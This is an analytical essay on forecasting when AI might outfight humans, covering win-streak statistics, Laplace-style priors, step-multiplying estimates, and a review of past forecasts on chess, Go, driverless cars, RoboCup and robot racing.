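If a program has the same probability p of winning each fight, and no fight affects the next, it wins five in a row with probability p⁵. For a program as good as its opponent, that is 1 in 32, or about 3%. At p = 0.55 the chance reaches 5%, a common cut-off for calling a result surprising. Five straight wins therefore rule out only win rates below about 0.55, at one-sided 95% confidence.

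So the program was probably better than the pilot, but we can't tell by how much. A program that wins 75% of its fights, the pass mark proposed earlier, would win five in a row about 24% of the time. We would need to see 11 straight wins to rule out win rates below 75%, and 29 to rule out rates below 90%.

These figures apply only to the same pilot, simulator and rules. More fights under those conditions would make the win rate more exact but would not show how the system performs under others. Likewise, no number of wins in ordinary games would have revealed KataGo's weakness against the adversary trained to beat it.

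Uncertainty about whether the program's skill carries over to real jets matters more than uncertainty about its skill in simulation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, after five wins, we expect the program to win 86% of further simulated fights. We think it equally likely that it would win 86% of fights in real jets, because its skill carries over fully, or only 20%, because it carries over badly. Our forecast for real jets is the average, 53%. If the program had won 500 simulated fights out of 500, the forecast would rise only to 60%, whereas learning that its skill carries over fully would raise it to 86% without another simulated fight.

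### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early machine translation researcher, thought people misjudged progress in computing because they took a first success as a sign that the rest was near. He argued that getting a computer to do something badly is usually much easier than getting it from there to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later applied Bar-Hillel's term, the "first-step fallacy", to AI research in general. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) revived the criticism and repeated a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

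Machine translation is an example of the fallacy. In 1954 a computer translated 60 Russian sentences into English at a rate of one every six or seven seconds, and the press covered the event widely, according to Asia Times. Eight years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) reported that experts could usually understand machine translations of scientific texts, but only with a lot of effort. He believed the remaining difficulty was of a different kind. For example, to translate "slow neutrons and protons", a person uses knowledge of physics to decide whether the protons are slow too, because a dictionary and grammar rules aren't enough to tell. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who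 studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project.

But Bar-Hillel also called complete automation of translation "wholly utopian", which now looks wrong. As late as 1995, *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (Macklovitch 1996) still took his side. By 2021, Mitchell counted translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. The fallacy is a reason not to assume that the last step is near, but it isn't a reason to assume that the step is far away or impossible.

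Dreyfus made a similar mistake about a physical skill. He argued that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, and Papert (1968) ridiculed the argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Sony's robot has since beaten professionals, but it did so almost sixty years after Papert's paper. Anyone in 1968 who expected a robot champion within twenty years would also have been wrong.

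Sometimes the later steps do come quickly. Humanoid robots cut their half-marathon time from 2 hours 40 minutes to 50 minutes within a year. One of Mitchell's examples of an overstated first step was a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. That description looks more reasonable now that a later OpenAI model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

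Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* suggests looking at the cases that remain to judge whether a first step will lead quickly to others. Moving from easy cases to harder ones works for learning to walk, because walking on sand or ice builds on walking on a firm floor. It works badly when much of the difficulty lies in events that are each extremely rare, because practice on common cases doesn't prepare a learner for them. Running a half-marathon faster builds on earlier progress, as learning to walk does. War is full of rare events, such as a surprise attack or a surrender to a robot. Air combat is probably somewhere in between, so an early success there should raise our expectations more than one in ground combat.

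### Publicity and misleading names

The public rarely sees a random sample of results. Suppose that twenty teams each build a program exactly as good as its human opponent, and each program fights five bouts. The chance that at least one of them wins 5–0 is 47%. If only that match makes the news, readers will wrongly conclude that the machine is better than the human. This problem hardly affects the 2020 dogfights, because the organisers chose the program by its results against other programs before it met the pilot. It is a bigger worry for robot fights that companies stage and film themselves.

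A demonstration can also impress people by measuring the wrong thing. Bar-Hillel expected governments to show off a machine that translated a whole scientific article, and he offered newspaper readers a calculation to protect them from the "propaganda effect". In his example, a human translated a page in about two hours for £2, and a machine did it in a minute for about the same price. But if a hundred scientists read the page, each would need six minutes for the good translation and twelve for the machine's. The machine would save two hours of translating but add ten hours of reading, worth £10. People watching the demonstration would see how fast the machine translated, but not the extra reading time. Similarly, if a ground robot in Ukraine needs its own crew, a video of the robot leaves the crew out.

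Publicity can speed up research as well as exaggerate its results. According to Bar-Hillel, the 1954 machine translation demonstration proved nothing to the experts, but the Soviet Union soon entered the field and led it within a couple of years. A famous AI victory could similarly attract money that brings later ones closer. But the extra work on translation didn't produce the result people wanted in time to save the American funding.

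A program can succeed at a task without the general ability that a human would need for it, though people often assume otherwise. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book on the AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that understanding great chess would reveal the core of human intellect. Chess programs went on to beat the best players without being able to do much else. Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who wins a dogfight can almost certainly also spot an aircraft, follow a radio call and recognise a surrender. The program that won in 2020 received its opponent's position as numbers, so its win was no evidence that it could do any of these.

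The name of a test can make it easier to overestimate what a machine can do. Mitchell borrows the term "wishful mnemonic" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed the code did what the names implied. He suggested a meaningless name such as "G0034", so that researchers would have to show what the code did. Mitchell finds the same problem in tests of "reading comprehension", on which machines beat people without having the broader ability in the name. "Boxing" is a similarly suspect name for a simulation that counts a punch if it lands with a force equal to the weight of a litre of water.

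This objection is weaker against systems with broad training. If a model can already write software and play games it has never seen, a new success may be better evidence that it can do other tasks too. Most of the programs that have won at combat-like tasks so far are narrow.

### When to start the clock

Some forecasters use only the time that has passed without success. The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened S times in n trials, its estimated chance on the next trial under this rule is (S + 1)/(n + 2). After five wins in five trials, that is 6/7, the 86% used above.

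Laplace's rule is awkward for events that could happen at any time, because its forecast depends on what we count as a trial, and it shouldn't. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if the past decade counts as a single trial, but 11/21, or about 52%, if each year counts as one.

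Sevilla and Erdil solve this by replacing trials with a constant but unknown rate of λ successes per year. For a given λ, the chance of no success in the next t years is e^(−λt). After T years without success, low values of λ are more plausible than high ones. Averaging over all the possible values gives a T/(T + t) chance of no success, so the chance of at least one is

P = t / (T + t)

As far as is publicly known, no AI had outperformed humans in any of the four kinds of physical combat by 2026. If we start counting in 2020, T is 6, and the chance of success in the next twenty years is 20/26, or 77%. If we start in 1956, when AI became a research field, T is 70 and the chance is 20/90, or 22%. The argument starts in 2006, which makes T 20 and the chance exactly 50%. The formula always gives 50% when the forecast covers as many years as the count, regardless of the event.

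The estimate depends heavily on when the count starts, and a milestone makes a late start tempting because it seems to open a new era. Just before the match in August 2020, counting from 1956 gave a chance of about 24% for the next twenty years. A day after it, counting from the match would have given almost 100%. The jump comes from discarding 64 years without success, not from the win.

Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule in this situation. The formula in effect counts one success that hasn't happened, so it is optimistic when the record is short. It gives poor guidance if we have reason to expect a long wait and have watched for only a few years. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since spending on AI and robots has changed a great deal since 1956.

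Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair Laplace's rule for a different forecast, the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person, would arrive by 2036. The ordinary rule, with each year since 1956 as a trial, gave 20%. Davidson saw that this figure depended on the absurd assumption that, before any research, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten.

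Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of achieving AGI in the first year. Under his preferred settings, if that chance is 1/N, it falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. To choose N, he looked at reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases. One was 11 ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. Another was famous mathematical conjectures, which each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson thought all of this evidence was weak. He favoured a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, and 1/300 gave only a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

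The table shows each method's estimate of the chance that AI will outperform humans in combat by 2046. The first-year chances are only examples, because Davidson chose his values for AGI rather than combat.

| Start of the count | Time-based Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1/20 | First-year chance of 1/100 | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 77% | 44% | 16% | 6% |
| 2006 | 50% | 34% | 14% | 6% |
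| 1956 | 22% | 18% | 11% | 5% |

If the chance of success in the first year is low, the starting date hardly matters, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure. The answer then depends mostly on the first-year chance, and nobody has good data on that for combat. A first-year chance of 1/20, which means even odds of success within 19 years, might suit air combat but seems much too high for war as a whole.

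Davidson's results barely change if a forecaster counts each month, instead of each year, as a trial at building AGI and adjusts the first trial's chance of success to match. So one commenter on a LessWrong summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, went too far in calling the framework useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning. The definition matters more when a trial is an amount of research or computing. Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if he counts researchers' working years, and to 15% if he counts growth in computing.

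A more important limitation, which Davidson admits, is that his framework deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to the goal, which is the only kind of evidence a milestone could provide. A forecaster who wants to use the 2020 match has to adjust the framework's result by judgement afterwards, and moving the starting date is a bad way to account for the match.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

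Other forecasters list the steps that success requires and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a robot must do four things to beat professional boxers by 2046: hit hard without breaking (0.9), track its opponent with its own sensors (0.8), learn to handle contact (0.7) and keep winning after boxers have studied it (0.6). Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.30, so the robot would probably fail even though each step looks likely.

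The multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. People often estimate each step separately, and the product can then be too low because the steps have common causes. Better simulators, for example, would help with all four steps. Suppose there is an even chance of getting them. With better simulators the steps have probabilities of 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, and without them 0.8, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.3. Each step's average probability is the same as before, but the chance that all four succeed rises to 0.44.

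Alternative routes also raise the total. If engineers have three independent ways of building such a robot, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. The routes probably aren't independent, though. If weak motors would make all three fail, the extra routes help much less, and if the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 0.3.

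In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will be in wide use by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps. They gave 60% to finding the algorithms, 40% to making AI learn faster than people, 16% to running it for less than $25 an hour, 60% to building cheap, capable robots, and 46% to having enough chips and electricity. The other five steps were avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, wars, pandemics and depressions, and they gave each between 70% and 95%.

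An obvious criticism is that any long list of steps produces a low probability. Ten steps at 80% each would give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and say their method would be unfair if they had missed parallel routes or estimated each step without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and that their estimates do assume earlier success. For instance, they expect factories to be built much faster in a world on its way to AGI, but they also expect a higher risk of war.

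These are the right questions, but the replies don't fully answer them. It is hard to imagine a world in which nine uncertain things have already happened and then judge the tenth. The total also depends heavily on single estimates. Raising the estimate for cheap computing from 16% to 80% would increase the total fivefold, though only to 2%.

Their list also can't simply be reused for combat. They treat war as something that could derail progress, and it might, by cutting off the supply of chips. But the war in Ukraine has also given armies a strong reason to develop autonomous weapons. And a fighting machine doesn't need to cost less than $25 an hour or do most human jobs.

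The argument that AI will outfight humans has four premises, but its conclusion could be true even if one of them is false. Multiplying their probabilities would therefore give the chance that the argument works, not the chance that its conclusion is true. For example, if skills from simulation carry over badly, AI pilots might still win because their aircraft can turn harder than any person could bear, or because they learned from real flights. Davidson also found that requiring several goals for AGI reduced its chances mainly in the first decades of research. His estimates for 2036 stayed similar because the model included no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had already reached.

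### What makes a milestone informative

A result should raise our confidence in a forecast only if it is more likely when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. Suppose we give even odds to AI outperforming pilots in real jets by 2046. A 5–0 win in a simulator might have had a 95% chance of happening if that forecast is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong, because simulated wins are much easier. The win should then raise our estimate from 50% to only about 58%. A long series of wins over ten pilots in real close-range fights by 2030 might have a 30% chance if the forecast is right and a 3% chance if it is wrong, so it would raise our estimate from 50% to about 91%. These numbers are guesses too, but choosing them forces a forecaster to explain why a result matters.

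Repeated trials reduce the role of luck, and varied opponents show whether a machine has a general skill or can only beat one person's style. Sony's table tennis results are useful partly because they show the results against each of eight professionals separately. An overall win rate would have hidden how much better the robot did against women than against men.

Reports should also include failures. The X-62A made 27 interceptions in 2026, but Lockheed Martin didn't say how many it attempted. Its success rate would be 96% if it made 28 attempts and 50% if it made 54. The causes of failures matter too. The Delft drone team quickly fixed the sensor fault behind two of its crashes. A drone that loses whenever its opponent does something new would have a much more serious problem, even with the same number of losses.

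Predicting a date requires results from the same test over several years, because we can't calculate a rate of change from one result. The test should also measure the thing we want to predict, so that we can see how much improvement is still needed. Suppose an air force held the same contest against a fresh group of pilots every year, and its AI won 10%, 25% and then 40% of the fights. Those three results would be a better basis for predicting a date than any single 5–0 win, even though the AI lost most of the fights.

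## How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of when machines would match people have been too late, and others too early. Computers beat the best Go players decades sooner than some people expected, while driverless taxis arrived years later than their makers promised. Nobody can yet check the forecast that AI will outfight humans by about 2046, but the older forecasts give some idea of how wrong it could be, and in which direction.

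In the table, "too late" means that the forecast date fell after the event, so the forecaster was too pessimistic about machines.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1957 | A computer will surpass humans at chess in 10 years | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, 1997 | "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | About 81 years too late |
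| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer, 2014 | "Maybe ten years" until a program beats a top Go player without a head start | The same match | About 8 years too late |
| 28 machine learning researchers, 2016 | Even odds by 2028 that a two-legged robot can beat the fastest runners over 5 km | A robot ran a half-marathon at a faster pace in April 2026 | About 2 years too late |
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Public rides with a safety driver in 2017, and without one in 2020 | Up to 3 years too early |
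| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car | At least 5 years too early |
| Mark Esper, US defence secretary, 2020 | "A real-world competition involving full-scale tactical aircraft in 2024" | AI and human pilots met in 2023, with no published winner | Unsettled |
| RoboCup's founders, 1997 | Robots will beat the human football champions by 2050 | Not yet | Open |

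### Go before 2016

Hut gave his forecast to The New York Times. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing Go program after a few months of study. That showed how weak the programs were, but not how fast they would improve. After AlphaGo's win, Hut admitted that he had been "way off". The argument that AI will outfight humans within twenty years has the opposite problem, because it relies on the pace of improvement without establishing how much improvement is still needed.

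The journalist who interviewed Hut himself predicted in 1997 that a computer's win over a Go champion would show that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. He no longer believed this after AlphaGo won, because it could only play Go. So people can misjudge what a milestone will mean as well as when it will come.

Forecasters who knew more about Go programs made smaller errors, but still expected the win too late. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes the program Fuego playing at grandmaster level against a top professional in a small-board game in August 2009. On the full board, the best programs still needed a head start of about four stones in 2014, when Coulom, who had written one of them, forecast that the win was ten years away. That may have been a fair estimate for the methods then in use, but AlphaGo added neural networks and won within two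 years.

### The 5 km race

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016, all of whom had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked about 32 tasks, putting each to a random subset of the researchers. One task was for a two-legged robot to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". The 28 people who answered gave even odds of this becoming feasible within 11.8 years, or by about spring 2028.

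That figure combines answers to two versions of the question. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, people asked to name the year when the odds would be even typically said 2026, ten years away, while people asked for the probability by 2026 typically said only 30%. The forecast was either almost exactly right or somewhat too late, depending on the wording of the question.

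In April 2026 the robot Lightning, made by the Chinese company Honor, won Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids at a pace that would cover 5 km in 11 minutes and 57 seconds. Berihu Aregawi set a road record for that distance in 2021 with a time of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that Lightning found its own way around the course. A remote-controlled robot finished about two minutes faster, but Lightning won because the rules favoured autonomous robots.

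Nobody has publicly raced a robot against the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets, as the task specifies. But the survey asked when the task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, and Lightning's run seems to meet that definition. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) calls the result a "net time", which in road races usually means that the clock starts when a runner crosses the starting line. Lightning beat the human record by minutes, so a delay in reaching the line would hardly affect the comparison.

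Under this definition, the task may already have been feasible in spring 2025, if a laboratory needed less than a year to build such a robot. Yet China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) describes a race that year in which only six teams finished, all in more than two and a half hours, with operators guiding the robots throughout. Someone watching that race would have had little reason to think that a robot could beat the human record a year later.

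### The rest of the survey

A forecast for one task can be right by luck, so it helps to check the whole list. Levermore (2023) reviewed all 32 tasks about six and a half years after the survey and judged that AI had achieved 10, compared with the roughly nine implied by the researchers' answers.

He also calculated the researchers' Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long. So they had no strong overall bias towards optimism or pessimism.

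The score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew only that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have matched it. But the researchers didn't know the total in advance, and Levermore's method of rounding their probabilities down made their score worse. When he shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

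The individual errors are more useful for a forecast about combat. The researchers had given eight tasks at least even odds of happening by then, but four had not happened. Three of those four were games, including StarCraft and Angry Birds, and the other was folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. Six tasks came sooner than expected, all involving language, speech, images or code. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

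Levermore judged games strictly. He did not count AlphaStar's high ranking at StarCraft II, for example, because the survey question required a program that beat the best players while watching a video of the screen. In February 2023 he counted the survey's 5 km race for robots as not yet feasible, but the robot Lightning ran a half-marathon three years later. Whether an expert survey looks too optimistic or too pessimistic about robots can therefore depend on when it is checked.

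### Self-driving cars

Driving provides the longest record of AI moving from controlled tests into an open physical setting. It began in March 2004 with a DARPA prize race for driverless vehicles across part of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Two years later, six finished a course on a closed air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and avoid other moving cars.

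Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and in September 2012 Sergey Brin said people could count "on one hand" the years until the public would experience the technology. In 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, began offering rides with a safety driver to selected members of the public around Phoenix, so Brin was right if those rides count. Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

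Musk's forecast was less ambiguous. In April 2019 he promised that Tesla would create more than a million robotaxis the following year by updating the software in cars it had already sold. Machine learning researchers surveyed the same year were much less confident. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median probability of 1% that autonomous vehicles would be the best drivers within one year and 20% within five. The researchers were answering a harder question than whether robotaxis would exist, but unlike Musk, they were not selling the cars.

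The last part took so long because driverless cars must also handle situations so rare that ordinary practice would hardly ever produce them. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over after a crash is usually the safe choice, but the car's software had not recognized that a person was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

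As of late 2026, robotaxis carry paying passengers without a driver in parts of several large cities in the United States and China. The companies still choose and map the areas where the cars operate. Driverless rides became available to the public in one area 15 years after a self-driving car first completed a desert course, and in several large cities after about 20 years.

This record fits the forecast about combat fairly well, though it is often cited against optimistic forecasts. If the simulated dogfights of 2020 correspond to the desert race of 2005, and the same delays follow, AI would win in some real settings by about 2035 and in several by about 2040. The comparison is strong evidence against forecasts of such wins within five years of the simulation.

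Combat differs from driving in ways that could shorten or lengthen the wait for AI that outfights humans. A robotaxi has to be extremely reliable. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer. A fighting machine would not need to be as reliable, since it could pass the tests proposed at the start while losing a quarter of its bouts. But an enemy would look for whatever confuses the machine and keep doing it, while other drivers mostly try to avoid hitting a robotaxi, and a confused robotaxi can usually stop and wait for help.

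### Esper's contest

Esper announced his contest between AI and human pilots three weeks after the simulated dogfights. According to Breaking Defense's *AI To Fly In Dogfight Tests By 2024*, DARPA's engineers planned live fights of one aircraft against another for January to March 2023, two against one that summer, and two against two in the autumn. Janes reports that the Pentagon tentatively planned to use L-39s, which are light training jets.

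An AI first flew against a human pilot in September 2023, in the modified F-16 described earlier. That was at least five months behind DARPA's schedule and a few months ahead of Esper's. Esper had probably either allowed for delays or chosen the year in which DARPA planned to hand the programme to the Air Force.

Whether Esper's forecast came true depends on what counts as a "competition". Even in 2020, DARPA's spokesperson declined to use the word and spoke of people and machines working as partners. A competition normally has a result, and the Air Force has not published one. Esper was right that the aircraft would meet, but people usually remember his forecast as a prediction about which side would prove better.

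His forecast was also easier than most of the others in the table, because he ran the department that was paying for the flights and was partly announcing a plan. Someone who predicts that AI will win such fights can't schedule the result.

### Football by 2050

RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, began in 1997. Its aim, quoted in Peter Attia's *And the 2050 World Cup champions are robots*, is for "fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer players" to beat the World Cup holders under official rules by 2050. This is the nearest thing to a long-standing public forecast about physical contests, because the robots would have to run, deceive and push against some of the world's best players.

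More than half of the 53 years have passed, and play is still far below that standard. In June 2025, four teams of autonomous humanoids held a three-a-side tournament in Beijing. The robots walked or jogged after the ball and often fell over, and some left the pitch on stretchers. TheScore's *Robots are coming for all of our sports* describes an older match in which the robots had wheels and so didn't need to walk. The winners of RoboCup's wheeled league scored only one goal against a non-professional human team.

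RoboCup also runs leagues in simulation, and its organisers hoped that teams would develop skills there and move them to real robots. Prokopenko and Budden, in *Is humanity just a phase in robotic evolution?*, wrote in 2015 that this rarely happened and was arguably becoming rarer. They explained that robots were expensive, which kept teams from poorer countries out of the physical leagues, and that motors and bodies improve more slowly than software. Teams with real robots had to deal with hot motors and broken parts, which left them less time for strategy than simulation teams had.

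Researchers tried for 18 years to transfer skills from simulation to real robots and mostly failed, which is a useful warning for the argument about combat. But the warning is dated, because reinforcement learning has since transferred running, drone racing and table tennis from simulators to real machines. Prokopenko and Budden expected hardware to keep lagging, but the sprinting humanoids of 2026 suggest that it can improve very quickly when companies spend money on it. Still, a robot needs more than speed to play football or box.

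### Current forecasts

Metaculus and Manifold, forecasting websites that combine probability estimates from the public, appear to have no question about a robot beating a trained human in a fight. None of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey involved fighting either. The closest available questions are about sport.

| Question | Forecast | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will robots beat professional footballers? | Median of December 2044 (May 2025) | 9 |
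| Will RoboCup announce a win over professionals before 2050? | 55% (May 2025) | Not given |
| Will a humanoid win a penalty shootout against a professional before 2035? | 57% (October 2024) | 26 |
| Will a humanoid beat the human marathon record before 2027? | 25% (July 2025) | Small market |

The football date comes from Metaculus' *When will robots win a game of association football (soccer)* (2023). It is close to 2046, but it only weakly supports the forecast about combat, because half the probability falls between 2036 and 2058 and only nine people took part. An earlier version of the page had a median of August 2048, so the date moved almost four years in about seven months. With so few forecasters, one or two people changing their minds could have caused that.

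*Humanoid robot breaks human marathon record before 2027?* shows how quickly such estimates go out of date. A robot would have to finish in under 2 hours and 35 seconds. Two half-marathons at Lightning's pace would take about 1 hour and 41 minutes, so 25% now looks low as an estimate of what robots can do. But the robot would still have to keep its motors cool and its batteries charged for twice the distance, and somebody would have to organise an official run before the end of the year.

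Expert surveys also contain indirect forecasts about combat. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer gave even odds by 2047. Fighting is a task that people are paid to do, so on a literal reading the forecast gives at least even odds that machines will be able to outfight soldiers by then. But when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for even odds was 2116. Soldiering is also an occupation, so the latest date the survey implies for even odds in combat is either 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording.

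Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap. The forecast date for all tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Neither figure is precise enough to confirm or rule out 2046.

### What separated early forecasts from late ones

Forecasters have not consistently underestimated software and overestimated machines with bodies. Go and driverless cars fit that pattern, but chess and running do not. Simon's forecast for chess was 30 years too early, and the researchers who expected a robot runner by 2028 predicted too late a date.

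The forecasters' interests explain more of the errors. Brin and Musk had products to promote and predicted dates that were too early, while Hut had nothing to sell and predicted a date that was much too late. But Coulom's date was also too late, although he had spent years on Go programs and might have been expected to overrate them. Simon had no product to promote, but he did have a young field of research to defend.

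How a forecast turns out seems to depend most on the kind of task. Go and running have fixed conditions, an exact measure of success and attempts that are easy to repeat. Progress on such tasks can look slow for years and then speed up when a well-funded team finds a method that works. Google funded the team that did this for Go. In running, the number of teams in the Beijing robot half-marathon rose from about two dozen to more than 100 in a year, according to China Today. Driverless cars attracted far more money but still arrived later than forecast, because much of the remaining work was handling rare situations that nobody had planned for.

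Chess is the clearest exception. Its rules are fixed, yet AI pioneers were still far too optimistic about it. In 1968 John McCarthy and Donald Michie bet the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a computer would beat him within ten years, and they lost. Levy later predicted, by his own account in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, that 1997 would be the first year in which a program beat a reigning world champion. He was right, perhaps because chess players and programs were by then rated on the same scale, so he could see how much of the gap remained. In 1957 forecasters had no such record to go on, and computers were far too slow.

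The Angry Birds forecast is harder to explain away. The researchers gave even odds that a program would beat the best players within about three years, but Levermore found that none had done so after more than six. It is plausible that no large laboratory tried very hard, but that explanation could excuse almost any game forecast that proved too early.

Home robots test the explanation in an open setting, since every home is different. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published a set of household challenges in September 2025. Robots were beating them within months. Although this makes 15 years look much too long, Holson could still be right about a robot that manages an unfamiliar house every day, because the challenges were specific tasks, such as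 opening a door with a round knob, that teams could practise and film.

Close-range air combat is more like the race than the taxi service, for the same reasons that made it a good test case for DARPA. If an air force repeated such fights often enough, a forecast of 2046 could easily be too late. Infantry combat in a town is more like the taxi service, except that the enemy creates the unusual situations on purpose, so 2046 is more likely to be too early for that kind of fighting.

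## Whether the pace can last another twenty years

The argument's fourth premise, that the pace of progress will last, is hard to defend as stated. AI improved quickly partly because companies kept multiplying the chips and people they put into it, and they can't keep doing that at recent rates for twenty more years. The inputs that robots need have grown much more slowly. But progress could also speed up, because AI may start to accelerate its own development.

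### What drove progress in software

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the inputs to AI have grown. The table compares these with estimates of growth in the number of robots from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. The table's last column is only a calculation from these figures.

| Input | Recent growth | Total growth if that rate lasted 20 years |
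|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train notable models | 4 to 5 times a year | Over a trillion times |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3 times a year | About 23 billion times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | About 3 times a year | About 3.5 billion times |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times a year | At least a million times |
| Number of robots in the world | Doubled in 6 years | About 10 times |

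Some of these rates have to fall. A company with 1,000 employees that doubled its staff every year would employ a billion people after twenty years. Money, electricity and factory space will limit growth in the number of chips, and sometimes local opposition will too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

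Algorithms have no such obvious limit, but their rate of improvement is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on what researchers count. Some improvements also help only on larger computers, so progress in algorithms might slow along with growth in the supply of chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing could delay AI progress. It uses the research group METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. In this model, if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

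The model assumes that computing power, not labour, limits research, so it rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research themselves. Its main test used only two families of language models. Still, the model shows how a slowdown that starts in a few years can delay a distant milestone much more than a near one.

A shortage of computing would hurt some kinds of combat AI more than others. HoloBoxing needed only one graphics processor and the Generals.io agent only four. Programs like these could keep improving even if nobody built another giant data centre. A machine that has to understand an unfamiliar building, civilians and a vague order probably needs a large general model, so it would depend much more on the supply of chips.

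### Robot parts and robot data

Robot builders have benefited from other industries. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) credits smartphones with cheap cameras and motion sensors, electric scooters with strong motors and high-capacity battery cells, and household appliances with $3 processors that outperform the main computers of robots from 15 years earlier. These parts will probably keep improving even if no one buys humanoid robots. But these industries don't need sensitive hands, so robot companies have to develop them largely on their own. Forethought guesses that robot technology as a whole doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and that AI algorithms do so in a year or less.

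Data is another constraint. Companies trained language models on text that people had already written, but no similar store of recorded physical work existed. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes one of the largest attempts to build such a store. By November 2025, the company had 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It trained its next model, GEN-1, on half a million hours.

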